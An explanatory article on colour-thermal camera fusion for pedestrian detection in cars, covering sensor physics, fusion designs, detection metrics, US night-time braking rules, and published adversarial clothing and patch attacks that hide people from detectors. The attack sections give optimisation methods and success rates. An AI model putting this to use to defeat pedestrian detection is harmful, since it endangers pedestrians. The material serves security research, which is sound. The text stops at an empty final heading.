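# Visible-thermal sensor fusion in self-driving cars and physical attacks on pedestrian detection

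## How does a car detect a pedestrian with a visible and a thermal camera?

Visible-thermal sensor fusion, also called RGB-T fusion (for red, green, blue and thermal), combines a colour camera with a heat-sensitive camera to detect people and objects. Its main purpose in self-driving cars, and in ordinary cars with automatic emergency braking, is to find pedestrians in the dark. *The Heat is On* (Bhupathiraju, Xie et al., 2026), a paper on the security of thermal cameras, reports that developers of automated vehicles such as Zoox and Nuro have adopted them. In private cars, thermal imaging has mostly been a luxury option that shows the driver a night-vision picture on a screen, according to *Windshield Integration of Thermal and Color Fusion for Automatic Emergency Braking* (Jobert, Delubac et al., 2024).

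Security researchers have built clothing, patches and heat sources that make such a detector miss a person or report one who is not there. How much their results mean depends on the cameras, the software that processes their images, and what the researchers count as a successful attack.

### What each camera measures

A visible-light camera records reflected light at wavelengths of roughly 0.4 to 0.7 micrometres. This light comes from sources such as the sun, street lamps and the car's own headlights. Headlights work poorly at a distance because their light spreads on the way to the pedestrian and again on the way back. Jobert and colleagues say the returning light falls with the fourth power of the distance, so a pedestrian twice as far away returns a sixteenth as much. Most of them work for Lynred, which makes thermal sensors, and the others work for the glass company Saint-Gobain, so they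 have an interest in recommending the technology.

A thermal camera records long-wave infrared radiation, at about 8 to 14 micrometres, which objects emit because they are warm. It needs no lamp. How much a surface emits depends on its temperature and on its emissivity, a number from 0 to 1 that compares its radiation with that of an ideal black surface at the same temperature. An opaque surface reflects whatever share it does not emit, and for this reason a thermal image is not simply a map of temperatures. Jungerman, Sadekar and colleagues (2026), in *VisionSIM*, a simulator of robot sensors, write the radiation that leaves a point as

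L = ε · U(T) + (1 − ε) · L_in

where ε is the emissivity, U(T) is the camera's response to an ideal black surface at temperature T, and L_in is the long-wave radiation that arrives from the surroundings. A human body has an emissivity of about 0.95, so its thermal image consists almost wholly of its own heat. Polished metal has a low emissivity and mostly mirrors its surroundings, and it looks cold wherever those surroundings are cooler than the metal.

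Each pixel records only the sum of the two terms. *Dual Band Thermal Videography* (2025) describes separating them as a heavily under-constrained problem in general, and its method relies on video from two infrared bands. An ordinary thermal camera records only one, so the brightness of a dark patch alone does not show whether the surface is cold or reflective.

### From the lens to the detector

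Glass blocks long-wave infrared, so thermal cameras have lenses made of other materials, such as germanium, and cannot work behind a normal windscreen. Carmakers usually mount the cameras on the bumper, where dirt collects and a parked car can block the view. Jobert and colleagues instead drilled a hole in the windscreen and fitted it with a one-inch infrared-transparent window, next to the colour camera.

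A thermal camera has an array of microbolometers behind its lens, one for each pixel. A microbolometer is a tiny membrane that warms up when radiation strikes it. The warming changes the membrane's electrical resistance, which a circuit measures. Jungerman and colleagues give 5 to 15 milliseconds as the membrane's typical time constant, long enough for a moving warm object to leave a smear behind it in the image. Current sensors respond to temperature differences as small as 0.05 °C, but their resolutions, from 320 × 240 to 1280 × 1024 pixels, are low compared with those of automotive colour cameras.

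The pixel count limits how far away the software can recognise a person. Jobert and colleagues work with a cautious rule of about 20 pixels of body height, and the distance then follows from the geometry of the lens:

distance = (body height × focal length) / (pixels on the body × pixel size)

For a person 1.8 metres tall, their 13.6-millimetre lens and pixels of 12 micrometres, this comes to 102 metres.

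A thermal camera's raw readings need correction before they form a usable image. No two microbolometers respond exactly alike, and their responses drift as the camera warms and cools. *Thermal Image Processing via Physics-Inspired Deep Networks* (2021) attributes this drift to the lack of temperature stabilisation in most low-cost models. Without correction, the drift would make a wall of even temperature appear patterned. Calibration, called non-uniformity correction, removes the pattern by adjusting a gain and an offset for every pixel. The reliable way to find the right values is to point the camera at a flat surface of known temperature. A moving car has no such surface in front of it, so automotive cameras generally use algorithms that keep re-estimating the values during the drive, without closing a shutter over the sensor.

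The software next adjusts the image's contrast. An automotive thermal camera typically delivers at least 14 bits per pixel, or 16,384 levels of brightness, while a detector's input usually has 8 bits, or 256 levels. Suppose a pedestrian differs from the wall behind by 100 raw levels. If the whole scene spans 1,000 levels and the software spreads them evenly over the 256 greys, the pedestrian differs from the wall by about 25 greys. If the scene spans 8,000 levels, the difference is only about three greys. Equalisation algorithms avoid much of this loss by spacing the greys unevenly. Plateau equalisation, which Bhupathiraju and colleagues describe as widespread in advanced thermal cameras, counts the pixels at each brightness level, caps each count at a set limit and redistributes the excess, so that a large uniform area such as the road does not take up most of the greys.

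The brightness of a person in a thermal image is therefore relative to everything else in view. *Online Photometric Calibration of Automatic Gain Thermal Infrared Cameras* (2020) models it as a value that the camera renormalises in each frame to keep the best temperature resolution. An attacker can manipulate both calibration and equalisation, as Bhupathiraju and colleagues demonstrated with heat sources.

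### Boxes, scores and thresholds

The detector is a neural network trained on thousands of images in which people have drawn boxes around pedestrians. Its early layers turn pixels into feature maps, grids of numbers that record where edges, textures and larger shapes occur. Its last part, the detection head, proposes candidate boxes and gives each a confidence score between 0 and 1. The YOLO family of detectors does this in one pass, while Faster R-CNN first picks out promising regions and then classifies them. Developers usually train a network on colour photographs and then fine-tune it on thermal images. Jobert and colleagues needed only 5,700 labelled image pairs for the fine-tuning.

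Software then discards every box that scores below the confidence threshold. Raising the threshold removes more false detections but also misses more real people. Jobert and colleagues set it at 0.8, whereas Zhu, Zeng and colleagues (2026) set it at 0.6 in *Physical Adversarial Clothing Evades Visible-Thermal Detectors via Non-Overlapping RGB-T Pattern*. A pedestrian with a score of 0.7 would therefore count as missed in the first study but detected in the second.

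A box must also be in the right place. The usual test is intersection over union, which is the area shared by the predicted and true boxes divided by the total area they cover. If the true box is 40 pixels wide and 100 high, and a predicted box of the same size is shifted 10 pixels to the right, they share 3,000 pixels and together cover 5,000. The result is 0.6, which passes the usual threshold of 0.5. With a shift of 15 pixels, the value falls to 0.45 and the detection counts as a failure, although the difference would hardly matter to a driver.

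With these two rules fixed, the miss rate is the share of real pedestrians for whom the detector produces no valid box. Accepting more false positives can lower the miss rate, so researchers often report a log-average miss rate, which averages the miss rate over settings that produce between 0.01 and 1 false positives per image. A lower score is better. *GFD-SSD* (2019) reports that the original baseline detector scored 50.48% on KAIST, a public collection of paired colour and thermal street images.

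The other common measure, mAP@50, runs from 0 to 1, and higher is better. Evaluators lower the threshold step by step and record precision, the share of reported boxes that are correct, and recall, the share of real objects found. The area under the precision-recall curve is the average precision for one class of object, and mAP is the mean over all classes. The "50" stands for the overlap limit of 50%. Both mAP@50 and the log-average miss rate summarise a detector's performance over many thresholds, but a car on the road uses only one, so neither measure gives the probability that the car will miss a pedestrian.

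### One pedestrian, four designs

When a pedestrian in a dark coat steps off the kerb beyond the reach of the headlights, the colour image shows a few dark pixels that differ slightly from their surroundings, while the thermal image shows a bright figure. Engineers can combine information from the two images at different stages of detection.

Early fusion merges the visible and thermal images before detection. The simplest version adds the thermal image to the red, green and blue channels and runs a single detector on all four. In *Early versus Late RGB–Infrared Fusion for Counter-UAV Detection*, a study of drones in flight, De Zan, Tavaris and colleagues (2026) replaced the blue channel with the thermal one because their detector accepted only three channels. If the two images line up, the pedestrian's heat and visible appearance are recorded at the same pixels. *Fusion or Confusion?* (2025),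 which tested fusion on aerial photographs of wildlife, puts the tolerance for misalignment at one pixel or less.

Mid fusion gives each camera its own feature-extracting branch and joins the feature maps inside the network. The thermal branch responds strongly to the pedestrian and the colour branch hardly at all, and a shared detection head produces one box from the combined features. During training, the network learns how much weight to give each branch. It has trouble when one branch is missing data, either because a sensor fails or because the cameras cover different areas. Rathinam, Pauly and colleagues (2024), in *Hybrid Attention for Robust RGB-T Pedestrian Detection in Real-World Conditions*, simulated this by blacking out parts of KAIST images. They added a module that ignores the blank regions, trained the network on partly masked images, and lowered the log-average miss rate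 by an average of 5.34 percentage points compared with an earlier detector.

In late fusion, each camera has a complete detector, and the software merges the finished boxes. For example, the thermal detector might report the pedestrian with a score of 0.8 and the colour detector with 0.7. One method averages the corners of the two boxes, giving more weight to the box with the higher score. Chen, Shi and colleagues (2021), in *Multimodal Object Detection via Probabilistic Ensembling*, combine the scores as probabilities. If the two detectors err independently and the prior probability of a person is 0.5, Bayes' rule gives 0.56 / (0.56 + 0.06), or about 0.90, which is higher than either score alone. If the colour detector reports nothing, the method can still use the thermal score. De Zan and colleagues describe the method as accepting a box only when both cameras detect the object, but that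 does not fit Chen and colleagues' own account. Under such a rule, a pedestrian hidden from only one camera would go undetected.

With independent detectors, each camera also has its own detector, but the car doesn't merge their outputs. It has two lists of boxes and needs a rule for acting on them. If it brakes for a box on either list, an attacker must fool both detectors to hide a pedestrian but only one to create a false pedestrian. If it brakes only when both detectors agree, the attacker can hide a pedestrian by fooling one detector but must fool both to create a false one.

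Alignment is harder in a car than in a laboratory. The two lenses cannot occupy the same spot, so nearby objects shift between the images more than distant ones. For the thermal camera in Jobert and colleagues' windscreen, a gap of 10 centimetres between the lenses would shift a person at 10 metres by about 11 thermal pixels and a person at 50 metres by about two. No single correction of the whole image would align both people. *Weakly Aligned Cross-Modal Learning for Multispectral Pedestrian Detection* (2019) found such shifts even in KAIST, whose images are supposed to match, and drew separate boxes for each camera. *Revisiting Misalignment in Multispectral Pedestrian Detection* (2024) shows image pairs from uncalibrated cameras in which the boxes around the same person do not overlap at all. Late fusion works despite small shifts because it only has to match boxes, but the two boxes around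 a person must still overlap enough to be matched.

Researchers have not settled which design detects best. Mid fusion performed best in *Multispectral Deep Neural Networks for Pedestrian Detection* (2016). Chen and colleagues later used late fusion and reported a relative improvement of more than 13% over earlier work. De Zan and colleagues got better raw results with early fusion than with late fusion, though on drones and with only 100 validation images. These comparisons used ordinary scenes, so they give little evidence of how each design performs when someone has arranged a scene to cause an error.

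### Adversarial objects and the attack success rate

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered to make a neural network give a wrong output. The alteration exploits what the network has learned to respond to, and it need not confuse a person. A physical adversarial object is a real thing, such as a garment or a patch, whose appearance to the sensor causes such an error. Fooling a network this way is harder than with an edited image file, because the object has to work through a lens, at changing distances and angles, and on a moving body.

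Attackers may want to hide a real person or create a false one. To hide someone, the attacker's object must lower the detector's score for that person below the confidence threshold. With a threshold of 0.6, for example, a fall from 0.9 to 0.55 is enough. To create a false pedestrian, the object must raise the score of an empty place above the threshold, and the car may then brake unnecessarily.

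The attacker's knowledge makes a large difference. In a white-box attack, the designer has access to the detector's inner workings and can calculate which change to each part of a pattern would lower the detector's score most. In a black-box attack, the designer lacks this access but may build the object against a different detector and hope for transfer, meaning that the object also works against a detector it was not designed for. A black-box attacker may still know about the car's hardware. Bhupathiraju and colleagues, for example, assume an attacker who has no access to the car's detector but has studied the manual of its thermal camera and experimented on a similar one.

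Attacks are usually measured by their attack success rate (ASR). For an attack that hides people, the ASR is the fraction of target pedestrians in the test that the detector misses. If a volunteer in adversarial clothing appears in 200 images and the detector misses the volunteer in 150 of them, the ASR is 150 / 200, or 75%.

The ASR of 75% counts all 150 misses, including any that would have happened without the clothing. If the same volunteer repeated the test in ordinary clothes, the detector might miss 40 of 200 images. Assuming those 40 situations would have failed either way, the clothing caused only 110 of the 150 misses. That is 69% of the 160 images in which the detector would otherwise have found the volunteer. If the miss rate in ordinary clothes were 70%, an ASR of 75% would be almost no evidence that the clothing worked.

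Zhu and colleagues report both miss rates, and the gap between their digital and physical tests shows how much the rate for ordinary clothing matters. On rendered images, their detectors missed people in ordinary clothing at most 0.4% of the time. On recordings of real volunteers, that rate rose to between 9.4% and 19.6%, depending on the detector. Their mid-fusion detector missed 76.5% of people in adversarial clothing and 19.6% of people in ordinary clothing. The same calculation as above puts the effect of the adversarial clothing itself at 71%, which is still large but smaller than the 76.5% miss rate suggests. A test of an attack that creates false pedestrians needs an equivalent control, a count of how often the detector reports a person in the same place when the object is absent.

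## How much does a thermal camera help at night?

About three quarters of the pedestrians who die on American roads die in the dark. *Pedestrians* (NHTSA, 2026), a fact sheet from the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, reports 7,080 deaths in 2024, with 76% in the dark, 20% in daylight and the rest at dusk or dawn. If the crashes with unrecorded lighting follow the same pattern, about 5,400 people died in the dark. *Pedestrian Traffic Fatalities by State* (Macek, 2025) had found a similar share, 77%, in preliminary data. Total pedestrian deaths have fallen from 7,593 in 2022 but were still 29% higher in 2024 than in 2015.

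In winter, the largest share of pedestrian deaths (33%) occurs between 6 and 9 p.m. In summer, when the sun sets later, the largest share (32%) occurs between 9 p.m. and midnight. This shift suggests that darkness itself matters, not only what people do in the evening.

Better night vision could save only some of those 5,400 people. NHTSA's "dark" category does not separate lit streets from unlit ones, and 84% of all pedestrian deaths happened in urban areas, where street lamps often light the scene for an ordinary camera. Some people step out too close to a car for any sensor to make a difference. Alcohol also contributes to pedestrian deaths. NHTSA estimates that 27% of fatal pedestrian crashes involved a pedestrian with at least 0.08 grams of alcohol per decilitre of blood, the legal limit for drivers in nearly every state, and 15% involved a driver at or above that level. Automatic braking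 could be especially useful with drunk drivers, since it does not depend on their reactions.

### The night test in the US braking rule

In May 2024 NHTSA adopted Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard (FMVSS) No. 127, which will require new cars and light trucks to brake automatically for other vehicles and for pedestrians, by day and in the dark. *Standard No. 127; Automatic emergency braking systems for light vehicles* (eCFR) covers pedestrian braking at speeds between 10 and 73 km/h. In the test, the car must warn the driver and brake by itself in time to avoid any contact with an adult- or child-sized mannequin.

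In the dark tests, the light on the track must not exceed 0.2 lux, roughly that of a full moon, excluding the car's headlights. Daylight tests require at least 2,000 lux, 10,000 times as much. Testers run the dark tests separately with lower and upper beams, so a car cannot pass by relying on upper beams, which drivers must dip for oncoming traffic. Driving Vision News contrasts this with another test programme, in which most night runs take place under street lamps and the only run without them uses upper beams.

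The standard leaves the choice of sensors to the carmaker. It also tests for false braking, so a car cannot pass by simply braking for everything. One of these tests uses a steel plate like those road crews lay over trenches, and the system fails if it brakes at least 0.25 g harder than the driver would.

The other test conditions are easy. The road is dry and nearly level, the sensors are clean, there is no rain or fog, and testers keep other vehicles and stationary objects at least 7.4 metres from the car's path unless the test calls for them. A pass is therefore weak evidence of how the car would perform on a wet night in a crowded street. The air temperature can range from 0 to 40 °C, and the upper end of that range can be difficult for a thermal camera.

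The legal deadline is still 1 September 2029, with an extra year for small manufacturers. On 24 November 2026 NHTSA proposed delaying both dates by two years, to 2031 and 2032. The proposed rule is open for comment, although the headline of NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years* presents the delay as settled. NHTSA's administrator, Jonathan Morrison, said that the technology "has not progressed as much as expected". Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety, a campaign group quoted in Perez (2026), *Feds Want to Delay Critical Automatic Emergency Braking Tech in New Cars*, called the proposal "an unnecessary delay".

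Carmakers are also fighting the rule in court. Their trade group, the Alliance for Automotive Innovation, sued in January 2025, and the case has been on hold since the next month, according to National Law Review's *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127*. The group's public objection is mainly about other cars. In a Reuters report carried as Boursorama's *Les États-Unis proposent d'accorder aux constructeurs automobiles jusqu'en 2031*, the group calls it unrealistic to require a car to stop from 100 km/h without hitting the vehicle ahead. A thermal camera would help little with that, since vehicles have lights and reflectors.

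NHTSA expects the rule to save at least 360 lives and prevent at least 24,000 injuries a year, across both crashes between vehicles and crashes with pedestrians. Even if every life saved were a pedestrian's, that would be about 5% of pedestrian deaths in 2024.

### How current cars perform in the dark

NHTSA bases its proposal partly on preliminary tests in which 2025 models had trouble consistently avoiding contact at high speed and in low light. The announcement gives no failure rates and does not separate pedestrian tests from tests with other vehicles.

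Teledyne FLIR, which sells thermal cameras, made a more direct comparison. Its *FMVSS No. 127 Pedestrian Automatic Emergency Braking Test Report* describes tests that the company ran with VSI Labs on a braking system with a thermal camera and on several 2024 production systems. The company reports that every system passed the daytime tests, but only the one with the thermal camera passed all the night tests.

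This is reasonable evidence that a system with a thermal camera can meet the standard. It is weaker evidence that a car needs one, although Teledyne FLIR calls thermal cameras "essential for effective nighttime pedestrian detection". The production cars came out five years before the deadline, so their makers did not have to meet the standard yet. The company also reports a counterexample from NHTSA's 2023 tests of five cars, in which the smallest and lightest car passed every scenario. The other four each failed at least two. Teledyne FLIR concludes more modestly that the usual sensors will struggle to meet the standard on vehicles of all sizes and weights.

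The mannequin's temperature also affects the result. A mannequin at air temperature would be nearly invisible to a thermal camera, so a fused system would have to depend on its colour camera. Teledyne FLIR sensibly recommends heated mannequins for future tests, but the test is fair only if the mannequin's surface is about as warm as a dressed person's. The outside of a thick winter coat can be close to air temperature, and a mannequin much warmer than that would make the thermal camera seem more effective than it is.

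The company also says that thermal cameras see several times farther than headlights reach, but that depends on the lens and the beam. With the lens that Jobert and colleagues used, an adult fills 20 pixels at 102 metres. Driving Vision News gives the range of a normal high beam as 150 metres. The two distances aren't directly comparable, because a person in a dark coat may be hard to make out even well within the beam. Still, the thermal camera's range advantage is likely largest over low beams and may be small or absent over high beams. A longer lens would extend the camera's range but narrow its view.

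### What the image collections measure

Researchers measure how much the thermal camera contributes by comparing colour-only, thermal-only and fused detectors on the same labelled images. The comparison is fair only if all three produce the same number of false positives, and it needs separate results for day and night. A braking test instead measures whether the whole car stops in time.

The KAIST dataset allows such a comparison. It contains 95,328 pairs of colour and thermal images from urban traffic in South Korea, with 103,128 boxes around pedestrians. A special rig gave both cameras the same field of view. Rathinam and colleagues describe the standard test, which uses every twentieth frame of the test recordings, or 1,455 daytime and 797 night-time images.

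Because of this mixture, a single KAIST score can hide a weakness at night. Suppose a detector misses 5% of pedestrians by day and 15% at night. If the day and night images contain equally many people on average, the overall miss rate is

(1,455 × 5% + 797 × 15%) / 2,252 ≈ 8.5%

which looks much closer to the daytime result. The collection is also less varied than its size suggests. Its boxes show only 1,182 different pedestrians, about 87 boxes for each, so a detector that has trouble with one person's dark coat may repeat the error many times.

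The FLIR driving dataset, which Teledyne FLIR supplies for driver assistance research, also has day and night scenes, with labels for people, bicycles and cars. Some of its image pairs are misaligned, so researchers commonly use about 5,000 aligned pairs, which makes the task easier than it would be with two ordinary cameras on a car. LLVIP has about 15,000 pairs from dark scenes, but it was designed for surveillance. Its two cameras are so similar in resolution and field of view that the same bounding boxes fit both images. A high score on LLVIP shows that a detector can find people in poor light, but not that it can do so from a moving car with badly aligned cameras.

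*Pedestrian detection in low-light conditions* (Ghari, Tourani and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 130 papers and found that about 48% tested on KAIST, while fewer than 6% used video that the researchers had recorded themselves in real settings. With so many groups testing on one dataset, some of their progress may come from fitting its particular streets and cameras. Other datasets cover harder conditions. ZUT, for instance, has thermal recordings in fog and heavy rain from four European countries, and KMU has them from summer nights. Neither includes matching colour images, so they can be used to test a thermal detector in these conditions but not to measure what fusion adds.

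### When fusion beats the better camera

Two cameras help most when they miss different people. Suppose that at night the colour detector misses 40% of pedestrians and the thermal detector misses 10%. A system that accepts a detection from either one misses only the pedestrians that both miss. If the detectors' errors are independent, that would be 0.40 × 0.10 = 4% of pedestrians, less than half the thermal detector's rate.

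Real errors are rarely independent, though. Suppose 5% of pedestrians are behind a parked van and neither camera can see them. The colour detector then misses another 35% of all pedestrians and the thermal detector another 5%. If those remaining errors are independent, the combined miss rate is

5% + (35% × 5%) / 95% ≈ 6.8%

Fusion still helps, but it cannot bring the miss rate below the 5% of pedestrians whom neither camera picks up. Accepting boxes from either detector also adds the false positives of both. If engineers then raise the confidence thresholds to remove them, they lose part of the gain from fusion.

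Fusion can also do worse than one of its cameras. For example, the thermal detector might score a pedestrian on an unlit road at 0.8 while the colour detector scores them at 0.1. With a detection threshold of 0.6, the thermal detector alone would find the person, but a plain average of the two scores is 0.45, so the fused system would miss them.

One remedy is to set the weights according to the scene's brightness, as in earlier detectors that Rathinam and colleagues describe. The network relies more on the colour image in good light and more on the thermal image in poor light. With a weight of 0.8 on the thermal score and 0.2 on the colour score, the same pedestrian gets a combined score of 0.66 and counts as detected.

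This remedy can fail because thermal images are not always good in the dark. In a made-up example, a pedestrian under a street lamp on a hot evening scores 0.7 in the colour image but only 0.3 in the thermal image, because the wall behind is as warm as the person. The night weights give a combined score of 0.38, so the system misses someone whom the colour detector alone would have found. A mid-fusion network combines features in a more complicated way, but it can make the same mistake. If it has seen mostly cool nights in training, it can learn to rely on the thermal branch whenever it is dark.

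Engineers can train a network not to depend on one camera. In their masked training, Rathinam and colleagues removed the entire colour image in 10% of cases and the entire thermal image in another 10%, so the network had to learn to find people with either camera. Their method requires knowing which regions are missing, which is possible when a camera fails or only one camera covers part of the scene. A hot wall is harder to handle because the thermal camera is working normally and nothing marks its image as unreliable.

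### Warm evenings, glass and distant children

The contrast problem follows from the radiation formula in the previous section. If a person's clothing and the wall behind have the same emissivity ε and reflect the same surroundings, the reflected parts cancel and the difference between them is

ΔL = ε · [U(T_person) − U(T_wall)]

When a pedestrian's surface and the surroundings are the same temperature, there is no temperature difference for a thermal camera to detect, however sensitive it is. Engineers call this thermal crossover, and it typically happens as the surroundings warm or cool past the temperature of the person's surface. When the road is hotter than the pedestrian, the person appears as a dark figure on a bright background. A detector trained mainly on bright figures may do badly with dark ones.

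A person loses contrast with the background well before their temperatures are equal, because the software has to fit the scene's whole temperature range into 256 shades of grey. If the shades are evenly spaced, a 10 °C difference between person and wall on a cold night, in a scene that spans 15 °C, covers about 170 shades. On a summer evening, a 1 °C difference in a scene that spans 30 °C covers only about nine. Walls and asphalt stay warm for hours after sunset, and most summer pedestrian deaths happen during those hours.

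A thermal camera can't see through glass. It records only the pane's own heat and whatever the pane reflects, so it misses people behind the windows of a parked car or the pane of a bus shelter, whom a colour camera can often see. The car may therefore lose its early warning that a person is there before they step into the road.

Low resolution matters most for small people. By the 20-pixel rule, the camera that can recognise a 1.8-metre adult at 102 metres can recognise a 1.2-metre child only at 68 metres. At 73 km/h, the top speed for pedestrian braking under the US standard, the car covers those 68 metres in 3.4 seconds. A lens with half the focal length would show more of the pavement on either side but would halve the distance for the child to 34 metres. Engineers can avoid this trade-off with more pixels or a second thermal camera, but both cost more.

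Teledyne FLIR, which sells thermal cameras, calls them a cost-effective way to meet the standard. Boursorama reports that NHTSA earlier estimated the whole rule would cost $354 million a year. Americans buy roughly 16 million new cars and light trucks annually, so this comes to about $22 per vehicle. That would hardly pay for a thermal camera on each one, which suggests that the agency expected most carmakers to comply by improving the sensors and software they already had.

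### Lidar, radar or better headlights?

Lidar sends out laser pulses and times their return, so it works without street lamps or headlights. It measures distance directly, which a single thermal camera cannot do, and it can pick out the shape of a person who is exactly as warm as the wall behind them. Ghari and colleagues criticize lidar for giving little rich information about the surroundings. At long range, only a few pulses may land on a pedestrian, which can make a person hard to tell from a post.

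Radar is already common in cars with automatic braking. It measures distance and speed and works in darkness and fog. But it gives only a coarse outline, and a human body returns a weaker echo than a large metal object. A thermal camera complements radar because it can indicate that something is a person, while the radar measures how far away it is. Zoox and Nuro use thermal cameras alongside lidar and radar.

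Better headlights help the human driver as well as the colour camera. By the fourth-power rule, however, doubling the distance at which a camera receives the same amount of light takes sixteen times the intensity. More light also dazzles other drivers. The US rule on adaptive headlamps in the Federal Register (2022) describes headlamp design as a trade-off between seeing far ahead and preventing glare. Adaptive headlamps ease this trade-off by dimming only the part of the beam that would reach another driver. In *Trump’s Transportation Department Moves to Modernize Outdated Vehicle Lighting Standards*, NHTSA announced a wider revision of its lighting rules, in which it will also examine glare.

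Better headlights and software may be cheaper than a thermal camera for a carmaker that only has to pass the American test, and the small car that passed in 2023 suggests they can be enough. The case for a thermal camera is stronger on unlit roads with oncoming traffic, where the driver must use low beams and a pedestrian in dark clothes reflects little light.

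## How can clothing or a patch hide a person from one camera?

A warm wall can hide a pedestrian from a thermal camera by accident. Researchers have also made clothing and patches that hide people on purpose, first from colour cameras and later from thermal ones. Much of this work is about surveillance cameras rather than cars. Most tests take place within a few metres of the camera, so their success rates do not apply directly to driving.

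### Adjusting a pattern to lower the score

In a white-box attack, the designer typically starts with a pattern of random colours, pastes it onto photographs of people and runs the detector on them. A computer then changes the pattern's pixels slightly in whatever direction lowers the detector's score for the person fastest, and repeats the process until the score stops falling. Developers train detectors in a similar way, but they adjust the network to improve its answers, while the attack's designer adjusts only the pattern.

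A pattern fitted to one photograph rarely works on the next. Designers therefore average the score over many photographs and over random changes of angle, distance, light and folds, a technique known as expectation over transformation. Athalye and colleagues introduced it with a 3D-printed turtle that deceived image classifiers. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial T-shirt! Evading Person Detectors in A Physical World*, applied it to clothing. In slightly simplified form, their objective is

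minimise over δ: (1/M) · Σᵢ E_t[ f(xᵢ with t(δ)) ] + λ · g(δ)

where δ is the pattern and x₁ to x_M are M images of people. Each t is one random change, such as a shadow or a fold, and t(δ) is the pattern after that change. The function f gives the highest score that the detector assigns to any box labelled "person". E_t is the average over the random changes, which the computer estimates from a sample. The last term, g, measures how much neighbouring pixels differ. It favours smooth patterns, since fine speckle survives neither the printer nor the camera, and λ sets how much smoothness counts against a low score.

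Suppose pattern A lowers a person's detection score to 0.1 from the front but leaves it at 0.9 from the side, while pattern B gives scores of 0.4 and 0.5. A has the lowest single score, but the method selects B because its average is 0.45, compared with 0.50 for A. If the detector's confidence threshold is 0.6, B hides the person in both views, while A works only from the front. However, the method would choose a third pattern with scores of 0.05 and 0.75 over B because its average is 0.40, even though the detector would still find the person from the side.

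### What a pattern loses between computer and street

The method protects a pattern only against the changes that the designer simulated. Printers cannot reproduce every colour on a screen, and fabric alters the colours further. Folds distort the pattern, part of it goes out of view when the person turns, and the camera adds blur and noise.

On a road, distance probably weakens a pattern more than anything else. A pattern that is 250 pixels high in the image at 2 metres is only 10 pixels high at 50 metres, and any detail finer than a pixel disappears. A designer can include small, blurred versions in the simulation, but is then limited to coarse shapes.

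### From a cardboard patch to a full outfit

Thys, Van Ranst and Goedemé (2019), in *Fooling automated surveillance cameras*, made a patch on cardboard for a person to hold in front of their body. A survey, *Physical Adversarial Attack meets Computer Vision* (2022), calls their method the first physical attack on person detection. They attacked the detector YOLOv2, which gives each box one score for containing any object and a separate score for each class of object, such as a person. Patches that lowered the person score tended to make the detector report something else, in one case a teddy bear. The detector still found 77.6% of people when the patch lowered only the person score, compared with 26.5% when it lowered only the object score.

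Those figures come from patches pasted into photographs. A patch of random noise cut detections to 87.1%, probably because it covered part of the body. The best patch cut detections by about 70% from that level. For the printed patch, Thys and colleagues showed video examples but gave no success rate.

Unlike cardboard, a shirt folds as its wearer moves. When Xu and colleagues printed the earlier patch on a T-shirt, it hid the wearer from YOLOv2 in only 18% of video frames. To simulate folds realistically, they filmed people walking in a checkerboard shirt and measured how the squares moved. They also modelled how printing changes colours. Against YOLOv2, their own shirt had an ASR of 74% in the digital test and 57% in the physical test. A version designed without the fold simulation reached 37% in the physical test. A shirt designed for Faster R-CNN had an ASR of 61% against that detector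 in the digital test and 47% in the physical test.

The shirt worked best within 4 metres and when the wearer roughly faced the camera. Its attack success rate dropped sharply once the wearer had turned by 30 degrees, and beyond 7 metres the camera could not record the pattern clearly. The success rate was 73% in an office and 54% at a busy crossroads. The researchers used a fairly high confidence threshold, 0.7, which makes people easier to hide. In digital tests against the detector it was not designed for, the shirt succeeded only 10 to 13% of the time.

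A single patch fails from the side because the camera records only a piece of it. *Adversarial Texture for Fooling Person Detectors in the Physical World* (Hu, Huang and colleagues, 2022) describes a repeating texture designed so that any piece should work alone. Three people wore clothes made with the texture and turned in a full circle 2 metres from a camera, indoors and outdoors. Averaged over nine confidence thresholds, the physical attack success rate (ASR) was 74% against YOLOv2, 70% against YOLOv3, 86% against Mask R-CNN and 93% against Faster R-CNN. For clothes with random colours, the rate was at most 9%.

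The 93% may overstate the attack's success. Those tests counted a person as missed if no box overlapped the true one by more than 50%, so a box that was much too large counted as a success for the attack. A box drawn around a person but twice as wide and twice as high overlaps the true one by only 25%, yet a car that brakes for it has not missed the pedestrian. Some of the same researchers later measured the effect of the overlap limit in Hu, Chu and colleagues' *Physically Realizable Natural-Looking Clothing Textures Evade Person Detectors via 3D Modeling* (2023). The repeating texture had a digital ASR of almost 100% against Faster R-CNN at the 50% limit but 22% at a 10% limit, so the detector had usually found the person but drawn an inaccurate box.

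The 2023 team designed their new clothing using 3D models of a person and the garments, and restricted the pattern to something like ordinary camouflage. They used the stricter 10% limit. Against Faster R-CNN, the attack success rate was 99.4% in the digital test and 85.9% in the physical test. In the physical test, clothes designed without simulated deformation reached 19.3%, and random camouflage 0%. Most of the physical effect therefore came from simulating how the cloth deforms.

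When the pattern designed for Faster R-CNN was tested on other detectors, its digital attack success rate was 92% against Mask R-CNN, a closely related detector, but only 23% against YOLOv3. An attacker who doesn't know which detector a car uses cannot count on the higher rate.

In *Physically Realistic Sequence-Level Adversarial Clothing for Robust Human-Detection Evasion*, Zhou, Chan and colleagues (2025) designed an outfit for whole walking sequences instead of single images. They gave the most weight to frames in which the person's detection score was still high, so a good average was less likely to hide views where the outfit worked badly. Against YOLOv3, the outfit hid the wearer in 94.7% of frames in the digital test and 86.2% in the physical one. It also transferred better than the earlier clothing, with a physical attack success rate (ASR) between 63% and 84% against four other detectors.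 These results are strong because the confidence threshold was only 0.3 and the overlap limit 10%.

The outfit did less well over whole video clips, hiding the wearer from beginning to end in 73.6% of digital clips but only 39.6% of physical ones. A car records a pedestrian in many successive frames, so a high rate per frame does not mean that the person stays hidden the whole time the car approaches.

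The bigger problem in applying this result to cars is the viewing angle. Zhou and colleagues designed the outfit for cameras looking down at 40 to 70 degrees, but a car's camera looks almost horizontally. In their digital tests, the outfit's ASR was lowest, at 87%, from 40 degrees, the angle closest to a car's view. The weakest rival pattern's ASR rose from 7% at 40 degrees to 53% at 70 degrees, which suggests that people are harder to detect from steeply above, whatever they wear. The 2023 camouflage method had worked near eye level, but its ASR averaged only about 41% from these raised cameras. Clothing made for one viewpoint can fail at another, so the new outfit would need a separate test at windscreen height.

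### Patterns made of heat

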